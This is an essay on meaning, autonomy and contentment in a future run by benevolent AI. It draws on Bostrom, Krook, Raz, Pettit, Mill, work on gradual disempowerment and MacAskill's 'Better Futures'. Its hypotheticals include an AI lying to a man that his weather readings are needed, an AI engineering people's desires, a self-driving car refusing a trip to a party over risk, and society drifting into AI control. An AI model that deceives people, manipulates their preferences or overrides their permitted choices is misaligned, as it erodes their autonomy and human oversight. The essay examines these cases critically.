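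Bostrom also expects that, once urgent needs are met, people will notice subtler reasons to act, such as honoring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these reasons to stars, which people can't see until the sun goes down. This is a guess, though it may be right. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complains that the book addresses people whose values are much like Bostrom's and says little about honor or having numerous descendants. Both would fit Bostrom's argument well, since people who care about them usually want to win honor themselves and have descendants of their own.

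A created goal can be more than a pastime if it answers a wish that only your own effort can satisfy and that you have reason to care about. Such purposes will last only as long as people want things from one another. Greenberg mentions a friend who still prefers discussing her problems with him to discussing them with an AI, but says this isn't true of all her friends. People who grew up with machines might be perfectly happy with a machine's wedding speech.

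An AI could make sure people still have these wishes by creating them. For example, it could make Joan's brother long for letters in her handwriting. His longing would be real and only she could satisfy it, so her purpose would be real too. But the AI would have changed what he wants in order to keep her busy, and he could reasonably object to that.

### Is it enough to love the good?

Bostrom also offers a theory of meaning as "encompassing transcendental purpose", on which a life can be meaningful without achieving anything. By his definition, quoted in a Goodreads review, a purpose is the meaning of a person's life if and only if it is encompassing for her, she has strong reason to embrace it, and that reason comes from outside her mundane existence. Chace, a writer on AI, explains that an encompassing purpose takes up a lot of a person's time and energy.

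Golf may fill a keen player's life, but her reasons for playing, such as fun and friendship, belong to everyday life. The drugged Sisyphus has an encompassing goal but no good reason to embrace it. A nun who devotes her life to serving God meets all three conditions if God exists and wants her service. The condition that the reason lie outside ordinary life is hard to apply, because Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how far outside it must be. A father's reason for bringing up his children is strong but very ordinary, and few people would think his life less meaningful for that.

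An AI might try to give people a purpose by drawing up a grand plan and assigning everyone a part in it. Philosophers have objected even to God doing this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kurt Baier argued that a God who created people for a purpose would degrade them, and a related objection is that people would have to defer to a superior being's aims. Some believers reply that all objective value comes from God, so God's purposes need no further justification. Nobody can plausibly claim that all objective value comes from an AI. An AI might point out good reasons for acting that people had overlooked, as a teacher can, but its instructions would not create such reasons.

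Bostrom avoids Metz's requirement because his definition doesn't require people to change anything. Hammerton reports Bostrom's argument that people in a deep utopia could still love and appreciate the good around them, and would have better opportunities to do so than people have now. Bostrom asks why that shouldn't be enough. In some traditional ideas of heaven, people contemplate God's perfect goodness and respond with love and happiness, and believers don't usually think this existence is pointless just because nothing there needs fixing. People on earth can also love the sea without being able to improve it.

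Wolf could reply that this leaves out acting on one's love. A woman who loved her friends but could never do anything for them would miss much of what friendship involves. She would be like Taylor's Sisyphus, looking at a finished temple he can't add to. Bostrom could answer that she can still write the wedding speech. Appreciation is most convincing as a source of meaning when people's lives also include things others want them to do. It also has to be more than a feeling. Alexander notes that people often describe a drug trip or mystical vision as the most meaningful experience of their lives. An AI could produce such feelings on demand, but they wouldn't give anyone a strong reason to embrace a purpose.

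If utopian lives turn out to have less meaning, Bostrom thinks other goods might make up for it. These include great beauty, challenges that fully engage people's enhanced minds, and pleasure, which he told Greenberg "might ultimately be the most important single thing". Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against meaning, so readers can't tell whether they would be enough.

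Suppose, using invented scores, that a good life today rates 5 for pleasure and 6 for meaning, while a life in utopia rates 10 and 2. If pleasure and meaning count equally, the life in utopia is better, by 12 to 11. If meaning counts one and a half times as much as pleasure, today's life is better, by 14 to 13. But if a life needs some minimum of meaning that no amount of pleasure can replace, the scores should not be added together.

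Hammerton also notes that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. The book is written as a series of lectures, and a fictional dean cuts off the last one before the lecturer gives a definite answer. Bostrom told Greenberg that he wasn't arguing for a thesis and wanted to help readers think for themselves. That is reasonable for a philosophy book, but someone designing an AI to give people purposes would still have to choose a theory.

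### Three weather readers

Suppose three people get up at six every morning to read a thermometer, a barometer and a rain gauge, and all of them love doing it. Nadia lives on an island with no other instruments, and fishing crews use her readings to decide whether to sail. An AI has told Tom that crews depend on his readings too, but it has better data and deletes his. Ilse belongs to a club whose members try to predict the weather with simple instruments and compare their scores over dinner, though they know that an AI can forecast it far better.

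None of the philosophers discusses these people, so the verdicts below are inferences from their theories.

| Theory | Nadia: people need her readings | Tom: an AI makes his readings seem needed | Ilse: her club openly invented the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor in 1970 | Meaningful, because she wants to do it | Just as meaningful | Just as meaningful |
| Taylor in 1999 | Useful, but too repetitive to be meaningful | Worse than the ox, which at least helps to build a temple | Meaningful only if the members create something of real worth |
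| Wolf | Meaningful | He loves protecting the crews but isn't protecting them | Meaningful if forecasting by hand is worth loving |
| Metz | Meaningful, because she keeps people safe | Little or no meaning, because nothing good comes of it | Some meaning, if the club produces understanding or friendship |
| Bostrom | A real purpose, and possibly the meaning of her life | He only thinks he has a strong reason to do it | An artificial purpose, and a more natural one if friends want her there |

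The theories differ most on Ilse. Learning to read clouds and wind is a modest way of understanding the world, so Wolf and Metz could both rate her favorably, but a stricter judge might call it just a pleasant way to pass the time. The theories largely agree about Tom. Only Taylor's 1970 view ranks him equal to Nadia, and none ranks him above Ilse.

Even on Taylor's 1970 view, the AI has no reason to lie if Tom would enjoy Ilse's hobby just as much. The lie might make him more eager to get up, but it doesn't make his life more meaningful on any of these theories. If Tom would never get up at six for a hobby, as someone defending the lie could say, then he must be getting up to keep the crews safe, and the AI leaves that wish unsatisfied every morning.

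A better defense of Tom draws on Robert Adams, another commentator in Wolf's book, who thinks that a magnificent failure can make a life highly meaningful. His example is the man who led the failed plot to kill Hitler near the end of the Second World War. Tom also tries to protect people and fails. But the plotter faced a real enemy and might have succeeded, whereas Tom never had a chance of helping anyone. Tom may still deserve admiration for his dedication, but he would have deserved it just as much if the AI had found him a job that someone needed done.

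A task can be needed even if whoever assigns it doesn't care about the people doing it. Like Nadia, the caretakers in Eden 2.0 have such a task, because a solar flare really might disable the AI's machines.

Joan's position depends on what the AI would do if she stopped cataloguing. If it would finish the job itself, she is like Tom. If it has firmly decided never to touch the boxes, the catalogue depends on her and she is more like Nadia. But the AI has created this need by holding back, and that may harm other people. A woman looking for her grandfather's letters, for example, might wait six years for something the AI could find in an afternoon. The AI could instead ask the residents to decide whether keeping the archive as a job for people was worth the wait. Joan would then know what kind of job she was taking on.

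## What is lost if people willingly let a wiser AI decide?

If an AI asked the people of Joan's town whether people should keep doing the archive work, they might tell it to decide for them. It wouldn't need to hide anything or trick anyone. It would know the boxes and the people waiting for letters better than they did, and it would probably choose well. For the same good reason, they might go on to ask it about their careers, marriages and taxes.

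### Handing over decisions

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, describes a whole society that does this. His imagined AI is far more intelligent than people and acts in their best interests, so nothing has gone wrong with its goals. The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. People have free will and autonomy, and losing their autonomy is an existential threat that no reward can make up for.
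2. AI is improving exponentially and will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will therefore hand it more and more decisions, until deciding for oneself only brings worse results and no longer makes sense.
4. Once machines make the important decisions, institutions will favor them and resist decisions made by people.

Krook sees a dilemma in the third assumption, because people can either insist on their freedom and live worse or give it up and live better. He argues that they are already giving it up, citing streaming services that pick people's music and a dating company that is considering having users' chatbots date each other to test whether the users are compatible.

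Krook expects people who stop making decisions to get worse at making them, as muscles weaken without exercise. He cites a Microsoft survey of 319 office and professional workers who used AI, in which those who trusted it more reported thinking less critically. The survey relies on self-reports and doesn't show that the workers had lost any ability. Krook also quotes a student who can't spell without autocorrect, but that is very different from being unable to choose a career.

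Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to make decisions for an adult it considers incapable. His example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled much of her life from 2008 to 2021. She told the court, "I just want my life back." Krook thinks the case shows how disempowering a guardian can be, even one who acts in a person's interests. But Spears objected to her guardian, so her case is weak evidence about people who would be glad to have one.

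Her fans also campaigned for her release, and she eventually got it. That fits Jedlička's objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Krook and others imagine AI taking over society's decisions without anyone challenging it. Jedlička expects people to organize against such changes and to resist when they feel their freedom is threatened. This is a good reason to doubt Krook's forecast, but it leaves open his question about what people would lose if they went along with it.

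### The happy slave

To defend his claim that no reward could be enough, Krook discusses what he calls the happy slave. In the 1850s, defenders of American slavery such as George Fitzhugh claimed that enslaved people were the happiest people in the world, because their owners housed and fed them. Krook replies that nobody in captivity can be truly happy. He quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

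Douglass was correcting observers who mistook misery for joy. His point is a good reason to distrust anyone who vouches for the happiness of people under their control, but it doesn't show that people without freedom can never be happy. Krook's AI doesn't whip people, sell their children or live off their work, as slaveholders did, and the people in its care might really enjoy their lives.

Krook avoids the hard case, in which people are happy without autonomy, by denying that their happiness would be real. This also weakens his argument. If losing autonomy were bad only because it made people unhappy, the objection would not apply to an AI that kept them happy. To show that autonomy matters in itself, he has to accept that the people are happy and then explain what is still wrong.

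The claim that no reward could be enough is also too strong. Soldiers and nuns promise obedience in return for things they value, and few people think they are all making a mistake. Krook probably means the loss of nearly all autonomy, but even then, someone whose own decisions had brought years of misery might reasonably prefer a happy life under guidance. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that autonomy is worth a great deal, so an AI would have to make much better decisions than people do to make up for the loss of autonomy.

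### When it makes sense to defer

Joseph Raz, whose conditions for autonomy include having real options, also gave a well-known argument for obedience. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority serves the people who obey it, and that it is normally legitimate if they are likely to act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by working things out for themselves. Krook's AI seems to meet this condition easily.

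Raz also thought that an authority's instruction should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than being one more thing to weigh. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a woman faces 100 yes-or-no decisions. She would get 80 right, the AI would get 95 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23, and the AI will be right on 19 of those. If she follows the AI only when she agrees with it, she will still get 80 right. To get 95 right, she has to follow it even when she thinks it is wrong. She could do better still by overruling it on subjects she knows more about than it does, but there may not be many of those.

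The American philosopher Sarah Conly defends forcing people to do what is good for them. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people predictably fail to reach their own goals because of common errors in reasoning. They smoke although they want to live a long time, and save too little although they want a comfortable old age. She would ban cigarettes, but she supports such laws only if they help people achieve what they themselves want in the long run and do more good than harm. She doesn't think these laws insult anyone, since everybody makes these errors, including lawmakers.

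An AI that knew everyone's goals could meet Conly's conditions far more often than a government can. But those conditions protect people much less if the AI also shapes their goals, as it did with Marek, the furniture maker. The number of rules matters too. A ban on selling cigarettes leaves a smoker in charge of the rest of his life, but ten thousand rules might leave him very few decisions of his own, even if each rule were sensible.

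Unlike Conly, Raz held that an authority is legitimate only over matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. On this view, a woman can accept an AI's judgment on the dose of a medicine and still choose her own husband, even if the AI would choose better. People may already make a similar distinction. In one study Krook cites, participants were willing to ask a chatbot for legal advice about property, tax and traffic, but not about divorce.

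This limit is the best reply to Krook's third assumption, since people can reasonably want to make some choices themselves even if the result is worse, as Scanlon does with his furniture. Raz didn't list these choices, though, and how much worse the result would be must also matter. If the AI knew that her fiancé was violent, she would want it to tell her, and it could do so as an adviser while leaving the decision to her.

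### A kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit explains what could be wrong with the happy slave's situation. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases all day, but only because his master lets him. Pettit later used the example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband indulges her in almost everything, but the law and customs of the time would let him forbid any of it.

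Krook quotes a definition of this kind, in which a free person is not "subject to the arbitrary power of another", but he bases his argument on unhappiness. Pettit's view doesn't depend on how people feel. It also applies to Tegmark's benevolent dictator, which could kill anyone through their bracelet.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere. On this view, a master who is certain never to interfere makes no one less free, and neither would an AI that was certain to stay kind. Pettit can answer that people would still be living by the AI's permission. Those who aren't bothered by that are unlikely to change their minds, but their view still depends on being certain that the AI will stay kind. The people in its care would mostly have to rely on assurances from the AI or its makers.

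Pettit doesn't object to all interference. Suppose a man worried about his drinking gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only with a day's notice. If he asks for it tonight and she refuses, she is following his instructions, and he can have it back tomorrow. People could defer to an AI on similar terms.

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French politician and writer, worried about people who stop asking for their freedom. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he warned that democracies might fall under a new, mild kind of despotism. A vast, protective government would provide for its citizens' security and pleasures and manage their main affairs. It would resemble a parent, but it would keep its citizens in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. They would put up with this because they had elected their guardians.

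Tocqueville thought freedom was more necessary in small matters than in great ones, because people use their will every day in small matters and lose the habit if someone else handles those matters for them. He also doubted that people who had given up governing themselves could choose good rulers. His argument suggests that letting an AI handle small decisions could leave people less able to make the big ones. Modern welfare states are some evidence against him, since their governments manage a great deal and their citizens still argue with them and vote them out. That evidence is limited, though, because no welfare state has offered to make decisions as personal as what its citizens should say to their children.

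### A right that people can no longer use

The obvious safeguard is to let people stop deferring to the AI whenever they like. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) helps show how much this protects them. Mill opposed nearly all interference with adults for their own good, yet he thought the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. He wrote that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free", because the reason for respecting the man's choices is his liberty, which this choice would end.

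People who defer to an AI don't sign such a contract, and they can change their minds at any time. But Mill also thought that mental powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Suppose the woman who used to get 80 of her 100 decisions right lets the AI decide for ten years, and can then get only 60 right on her own. She still has the right to leave the AI, but leaving would now mean 35 more mistakes in every hundred decisions, up from 15 more at the start.

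Raz's test makes this worse because it compares the AI with the woman as she is now, so the AI's claim to authority gets stronger as her judgement gets weaker. An AI could make itself a legitimate authority by letting people forget how to decide. The test should instead compare the AI with the person she would have been if she had kept making her own decisions.

She also needs good judgement to know when to leave. If the AI started making worse decisions, she might not notice. She could ask a second AI to check the first, but she would then have to decide which to believe.

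Her position is still better than the position of Mill's slave, because people can relearn skills and nobody would stop her from trying. Her children's position may be worse than hers. She at least knew what it was like to decide when she chose to defer. They might never have made a serious decision, and nobody would have asked them whether they wanted to live this way.

### A task, a life and a government

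When people let an AI do a task, such as driving, they choose the goal and can usually tell whether the AI has achieved it, but if they let it run their lives, it chooses the goals too. One person's willingness to defer can't justify handing government to an AI, because a government also makes decisions for people who never agreed to defer. Even a majority vote would bind the minority and everyone born later.

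An AI given one task can end up making larger decisions. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, which is a strong case for letting the car drive. He then imagines a much cleverer car, designed to do everything it can to prevent harm, that refuses to take you to your best friend's birthday party on a wet Sunday night. The car is now deciding whether the party is worth the risk, instead of just how to get you there safely.

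AI companies argued publicly about these distinctions in November 2026. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, it becomes irrational or even unethical to refuse. Their view is close to Krook's third assumption, except that they welcome the result.

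Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" should eventually go to AI. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

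Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

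Amodei also distinguished governing from doing tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026) adds that, in his view, people may want to take part in some activities even when AI does them better, so that they still understand and control important things. Raz's limit rests on a similar idea.

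Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without changing their products. But the two sides sound alike on governing, at least, because Altman had used the same words, "terrible idea", that month about gradually handing over society's future. Amodei's past remarks about life-critical cases fit his distinction if they concern tasks such as driving or surgery. We can't tell from any of these statements what the unnamed employees believe.

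The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that the reply matches what Amodei has always said in public and that Axios framed the issue uncharitably. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) is more worried that none of the companies has a good plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI. Every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building it. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that the companies' attempt to replace people with machines is itself undemocratic, because nobody voted for it.

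The executives argued mostly about tasks and governments. A society could keep its elections, limit AI to tasks, and still be full of people who ask an AI whom to marry. Amodei's earlier essay did discuss this danger in its passage about AI "puppeting" people, but a rule that keeps AI out of government would not prevent it.

### Losing control without choosing to

Many people who expect AI to take charge don't want it to. Dean Ball, who leads a group at OpenAI that studies the long-term future, calls this expectation the "silent consensus". As The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”*, he said in a lecture that people in the industry share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who said that rule by a benevolent AI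 was "not my preferred outcome" but that he could see no other.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how a society could lose control in this way without any AI seizing power or anyone choosing to give up control. It argues that economies and governments serve people both because people deliberately influence them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they need people's work. In the United States, pay for labor makes up about 60% of national income. A state that relies on its workers' taxes has good reason to look after them, and it would have much less reason if it relied instead on taxes from AI companies' profits.

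Competition would push companies to let AI decide, because a company that had people check every decision would be slower than its rivals and lose business to them. The winners could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace more people. Managers might have a sensible reason for each step and still dislike the overall result.

People could also get richer while this was happening. Suppose people control all 100 units that an economy produces each year. AI then expands it to 2,000 units, of which people control 200. They have twice as much as before, but they direct only a tenth of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that growth could hide it. The right to withdraw wouldn't help much, because a person or company that went back to human decisions would fall behind. Nearly everyone would have to go back together,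 and Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Jedlička objects that they describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that could slow the process, such as protest. Mills reports that AI leaders privately fear a growing public backlash. Ball points out that people who believed in the silent consensus five or ten years ago would have expected far more unemployment by now. He admits he could be wrong, particularly if companies run entirely by AI begin to outcompete those run by people. A backlash also depends on people minding what is happening, and few may mind if incomes keep rising and the AI keeps deciding well.

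## Could a contented civilisation miss most of what it could have become?

Suppose the AI does keep deciding well for a thousand years. The people of Joan's town are healthy and cheerful in every generation, and they rate their lives at nine out of ten, as she did. Some philosophers think such a civilisation could still be a disaster on the scale of human extinction, because it would have lost the chance to become something far better.

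### Catastrophe without suffering

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes a "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the highest possible productivity and control over nature, but the resulting civilisation is badly and permanently deficient. In one example, machines replace people and turn out to feel nothing, leaving what Bostrom calls "an uninhabited society". An EA Forum article on dystopias explains how this could happen as people hand over more and more work to AI agents or digital copies of themselves. Consciousness may be impossible in a computer, or beings without it may work more efficiently and crowd out the rest. The machines might still insist that they were conscious and that their lives were worth living.

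In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world with civilisation intact but "locked into a terrible form". He sorts such worlds by how many of their members want them. In some, a few people force the system on everyone else, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In others, nobody wants the system. Scott Alexander imagines a society whose members all give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day because the others would kill anyone who stopped. In a desired dystopia, most people want the world they have. They might, for example, keep committing a grave injustice because they never recognise it as one.

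Bostrom and Ord define an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential, which doesn't require pain or death. Ord thinks extinction would be so bad mainly because it would rule out everything good that people might have gone on to do. If he is right, a contented civilisation that ruled out nearly as much forever would be nearly as bad. The loss has to be permanent, because people who spent two centuries on soma and then tired of it would have lost that time but would still have their potential. Someone who thinks extinction is bad mainly because it kills everyone alive will not accept the comparison.

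Only drastic losses count as existential catastrophes, but smaller ones can matter as much. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a case in which a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would make the future permanently 5% worse by making it more authoritarian and less diverse. If survival without such a government is worth 100 and extinction 0, taking the 1% risk has an expected value of 99, while the world government guarantees 95. A method of keeping people content could likewise do more harm than good, even if they lost only 5% of what they might have had.

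### How one mistake could cost so much

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that a future can look wonderful and still lose most of the value people could have achieved. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. These people have restored the natural world, and hardly any animals or machines suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that this future has less than half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach, though most readers would probably think it about as good as a future could be.

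They define "half the value" with a gamble. The utopia has less than half the value of the best feasible future if a coin toss between that future and early extinction would be better than a guaranteed utopia. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, they admit that their intuitions strongly favor a guaranteed utopia over a 10% chance of the best future, but they think those intuitions are mistaken.

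They argue partly from history. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and often even the victims didn't see that these things were wrong. Today farmers keep tens of billions of animals in misery each year. People who don't care about animals usually think the world is making some other terrible mistake, such as abortion, extreme inequality or the loss of faith.

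A rich and happy civilisation could make new mistakes, including one about well-being itself. It might fill the universe with "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss who have no real autonomy and never grow. If an objective-list theory is correct, that universe would lack almost everything of value. If hedonism is correct, a civilisation of striving, learning and friendship would be wasteful, because it could have used the same resources to run happiness machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that neither choice is safe, without taking sides. They say the same of many other decisions, such as what rights to give digital beings or how different from one another lives should be.

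Their model calculates the value of a future by multiplying several scores between 0 and 1, so one very low score makes the value low, however high the others are. Three invented civilisations show how much this differs from taking an average.

| Civilisation | Happiness | Autonomy | Variety | Knowledge | Treatment of digital beings | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at everything | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
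| Fair at everything | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Happy but managed | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

The managed civilisation has a higher average score than the one that is fair at everything, but less than half the value. Now suppose each of the five scores is random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The expected value of the future is then ½ to the fifth power, or about 0.03. The best future in a thousand has a value of about 0.48, but one that beats three quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034. Only about 1.5% of futures are even half as good as the best in a thousand.

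MacAskill and Moorhouse also illustrate the stakes with an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the futures in which it survives are on average a tenth as good as the best. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Removing every risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, while making every surviving future ideal would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. This is a reason to care about the problem, but it doesn't show that anyone can solve it. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his approach is that people may not be able to do much to improve the far future.

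The model doesn't show that value multiplies. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the idea with examples, such as a person who has everything except good mental health and may be little better off than average. This is convincing for severe depression, which can spoil the enjoyment of everything else, but less so for autonomy, because Joan's friendships don't seem to lose nine tenths of their worth when an AI manages her career. The results also depend on the number of factors, since each extra random factor halves the expected value. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* adds that a product of positive numbers can't be negative, so the model leaves out futures worse than extinction, such as one in which people spread suffering wild animals across the universe.

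Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the summary, argued that if the value of the future depends on getting a great many things right, people who correct one mistake will still be making many others. They might raise the value from a ten-billionth of the maximum to a billionth. He thinks far more is at stake in worlds where people tend to get everything right, for instance because they reason and bargain well. MacAskill replied that with only five factors, people might already have four right. Moorhouse added that the expected value also rises if the factors go well or badly together. If all five random scores were always equal, the expected value would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, although no single score would be higher on average. A general ability to find and fix mistakes could have this effect, and some ways of making people content would weaken that ability.

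### How would anyone find out?

People discover many mistakes because somebody is unhappy. Patients complain that a drug makes them ill, or tenants complain that a new housing estate is lonely, and eventually someone investigates. Any plan to make a whole civilisation content depends on a theory of what is good for people, and that theory could be wrong. If the plan makes people content with whatever they have, they will be content even if the theory is wrong, and the plan will have removed one of the main ways people could notice that it has failed.

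By making everyone content, the planners would lose a way to test their theory. Suppose, for illustration, that they give the theory an even chance of being right, and that in an ordinary society 90% of people would be content if it were right and 30% if it were wrong. Finding that one randomly chosen person was content should then raise their confidence from 50% to 75%. But if the plan makes everyone content in either case, their confidence should stay at 50% however many people they ask.

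Hedonists have reason to worry about this too. Bostrom's unfeeling machines would report that their lives were going well, but by a hedonist's standard their world would contain nothing good. People born unable to feel pain face a simpler version of the danger, since they often injure themselves badly without noticing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people who reach a better future to see, after a while, how much room for improvement remains, just as people who get a job they longed for soon want something more. This restlessness might gradually lead a civilisation toward much better futures. But they warn that people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so that everyone is highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances" and feels no need to look further.

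However, discontent is an unreliable guide to whether something is wrong. Many victims of past injustice accepted their situation, and many fortunate people are dissatisfied for no good reason. A society that found a better way of detecting mistakes might lose little by giving up discontent.

People can look for faults without being discontented. A mathematician in an excellent mood can look for a gap in a proof, and airlines investigate near misses that no passenger noticed. In Pearce's world without suffering, dips in mood could still warn people of problems, but only if real problems caused the dips.

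The treatment of animals is a harder test, because animals can't explain what is wrong and most of the people who campaign for them are not suffering themselves. Root Quarterly's *The Long Reflection* (2020), an extract from Ord's book, describes how people became aware of the harm to animals and the environment only very recently, after industry had done severe damage in the twentieth century. Comfortable people can evidently recognise a wrong they benefit from, but they may take a long time, and what they learned in this case upset many of them. This kind of criticism would probably continue if an AI left people happy with their own lives but still able to feel distress about what happens to others. An AI that made them content with everything might leave them untroubled by what they read about animals.

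*Moral Teleology* argues that some mechanisms consistently push societies toward moral improvement, especially when the right institutions support them. If so, lasting moral errors are less likely than MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. But those mechanisms developed in societies with many dissatisfied people, and they have never been tested in a society without any, because none has existed.

A civilisation could protect itself by letting some communities live without the AI's management. People could then compare what each kind of community had discovered, made or understood, rather than how satisfied its members were. This would work only if people in the managed communities were still curious enough to look and could be disappointed by what they saw. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the search for mistakes can also go too far. A society terrified of moral error might become so meddling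 and suspicious that it did more harm than the errors would have done.

### The case for leaving contented people alone

Someone who favors contentment can argue that nobody has been wronged. If everyone in a civilisation is content and always will be, none of them has a complaint, and the happier or wiser people who might have lived instead don't exist to make one. The loss appears only when somebody compares the real world with an imaginary one. A woman who enjoys her work and loves her family hasn't suffered a catastrophe just because she might have been a great composer, yet the same kind of comparison would make her life, and almost any other, look like a failure.

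This is a strong reply when everyone really is content, but many desired dystopias would have victims. If the contented people kept conscious machines in misery, the machines would have a serious complaint even if no human ever complained. An objective-list theorist will also say that the contented people can lose something without complaining, because nobody complains about missing a good they have never heard of.

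The largest estimates of lost value depend on controversial assumptions about scale. On some moral views, achievable value grows in proportion to the resources used. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on those views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. The EA Forum article notes that a classical utilitarian might count it as a dystopia if everyone always lived as well as the most privileged people do today. By contrast, someone who cares chiefly about preventing suffering might see no catastrophe in Bostrom's world of unfeeling machines, and someone who thinks one flourishing planet is enough would not see unused galaxies as a loss.

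MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that it is surprisingly hard to work out a consistent theory on which the common-sense utopia is nearly ideal. Such a theory needs an upper limit on value, low enough for a single happy solar system to get at least halfway there. If the theory also measures good and bad things separately and treats them alike, a solar system's worth of misery would do as much harm as the utopia does good. A civilisation spread across ten billion trillion stars would then lose half its possible value because of misery around one of them.

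A theory can avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit, but then tiny changes matter far too much. If millions of galaxies of happiness exactly cancelled out millions of galaxies of misery, the future would be worth nothing, yet adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great. A commenter, OscarD, suggested multiplying average well-being by a number that rises more and more slowly as the population grows. MacAskill agreed that this solves the problem of tiny changes, but he thought the theory would probably imply that early extinction was good. He also said the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed something similar.

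These difficulties are real, but the opposing view has an equally awkward consequence. If value grows in proportion to resources, people should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. Many people would rather accept an untidy theory than take that gamble.

Averaging the views doesn't easily settle the matter either. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which two views with an upper limit rate the utopia at 0.8 of the best feasible future, and one without a limit rates it at 0.0001. The average is about 0.53, barely enough to make the utopia mostly great. But this assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the view without a limit should count for more when people compare good futures. A critic could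 object that the most demanding view would then determine the answer for everyone else.

Moorhouse himself warns against treating a small fraction of the maximum as worthless. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he says that the joy, freedom and discovery in such a world would be real and could far exceed all the good people have enjoyed so far. He also accepts that someone can coherently want only that their own part of the universe goes well and that nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere. So "catastrophe" is a misleading word for a future that nearly everyone alive today would be overjoyed to get.

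A society may also be unable to fix its values permanently. MacAskill has compared society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* describes this picture as resting on three contentious claims: that society is still soft, that people can shape its future values, and that past societies have tended to harden after an early period of change. If future people could always change their minds, a long spell of contentment would delay what civilisation could become without preventing it. An AI that shaped what each new generation wanted might make change much less likely, though nobody knows whether it could do so for thousands of years.

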